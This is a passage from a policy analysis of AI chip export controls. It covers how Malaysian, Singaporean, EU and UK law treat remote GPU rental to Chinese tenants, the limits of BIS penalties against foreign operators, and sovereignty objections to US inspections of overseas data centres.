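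The permit applies to shipments. If a Malaysian operator gives a Chinese tenant five times as many GPUs, no GPUs leave the country, so the operator has nothing to declare. The 2025 measure doesn't require operators to report large foreign tenants, though Malaysia could impose such a requirement.

Singapore relies on its own laws against lying about the goods, as in the Megaspeed inquiry. In early 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive or use the equipment. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware (*Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*) reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

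Fraud law can cover some rentals that customs law can't. If a buyer tells a supplier that only local companies will use the GPUs while planning to rent them to a Chinese firm, the lie may be a crime even if the GPUs never move. But if the buyer meant what it said and found the Chinese customer a year later, which is usually closer to how drift happens, it is much harder to call the original statement fraudulent.

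**The European Union.** The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to export listed items from the EU. Under Article 4, the authorities can also require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such an intended use must report it.

These rules would apply if an operator in Frankfurt sent its GPUs to China. If a Chinese company logs in to them instead, the hardware stays in the EU. The regulation also restricts technical assistance for the same weapons and military uses, and an official might argue that renting out GPUs counts as assistance, but that argument would not cover ordinary commercial training.

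**The United Kingdom.** British government guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, says that licensing depends on where the person using controlled technology is, rather than where the server is. The owner of a controlled chip design stored in London needs a licence if an engineer in Shanghai opens it, but no controlled design goes abroad if that engineer only trains a shopping assistant on GPUs in London. The UK also requires licences for technical assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

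The British test would also treat a Beijing company's staff differently depending on where they are, whereas § 744.24 depends on where the company is headquartered. But a GPU licence could copy the guidance's requirement that a company make sure nobody abroad can still access a technology after the licence for it expires. Currently, a tenant can keep using GPUs after the US licence for them expires.

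### Penalties for an operator abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a foreign operator but may struggle to collect the money. An operator in Jakarta may have no US bank account, and courts in most countries won't enforce another government's penalties. The largest recent fines were against American companies. BIS obtained $252 million from Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Cadence's penalty made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025.

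BIS can put more pressure on a foreign operator by denying its export privileges, which cuts off its supply of GPUs and parts. In an urgent case, BIS can issue a renewable 180-day temporary denial order without first hearing from the operator.

Adding a company to the Entity List requires less proof. A committee of several US departments can list a company without establishing a violation if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to sell the company controlled items, and many banks and business partners avoid it even when the law doesn't require them to. The lower standard of proof helps BIS deal with an operator whose records it can't obtain, but it also makes mistakes more likely and harder to challenge.

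Criminal charges can frighten executives who travel or have family in the United States, but they have less effect on someone who stays in a country that won't extradite them. An indictment can still ruin that person's business, because suppliers who learn of it may stop selling to them.

None of these measures lets BIS switch off GPUs that are already installed. An operator on the Entity List could continue serving the tenant responsible for the problem, at least until enough machines broke down. Only the operator, the host government or a court with jurisdiction over the operator can end the service immediately.

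### Pressure on host governments

BIS therefore also puts pressure on host governments by using the November 2026 rule to threaten countries that tolerate evasion. The threatened measures include temporary bans on exports to the people and companies involved, as well as the import restrictions and licence requirements already described.

Measures against a whole country are crude. A Brazilian hospital could lose its supply of GPUs because of what an unrelated cloud company did. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't published country-by-country evidence for the five countries whose imports it restricted. Without that evidence, a government can't easily tell what it must fix.

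BIS can also work with host governments. According to its annual report, recent US trade agreements require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. These agreements may make it easier for those governments to share company records or send their own inspectors.

### The sovereignty objection

A US official who reads customer records in Kuala Lumpur is doing work that Malaysia would normally leave to its own officials. The customers may include Malaysian banks, hospitals and government departments with no connection to China. The host government may suspect that an inspector looking for one customer will learn about all of them, and local privacy law may forbid the operator from handing over the records. India raised a similar objection to American inspections of its Cray supercomputer in the 1980s.

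The usual reply is that access to the chips is conditional. Nobody has a right to buy an American GPU, and the United States may refuse exports to a buyer that won't accept inspections. The operator and host government can still refuse an inspection if they accept that future shipments may stop.

This reply is convincing when the buyer agreed to inspections before delivery. It is weaker for a Malaysian operator that imported its GPUs without a licence in 2024 and only later learned that it needed permission to keep some of its customers. The operator can refuse a visit, but it has already paid for the GPUs and may depend on American suppliers for repairs, so its choice is less free than the reply suggests.

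A joint visit would address much of the objection. Malaysian officials could use their own powers to examine the records, then tell BIS only whether any D:5 company had exceeded the threshold. BIS would have to trust their work, and might reasonably ask to choose some of the sites and dates. A country that wants a steady supply of GPUs would probably find this arrangement easier to accept than letting American officials read the customer list.
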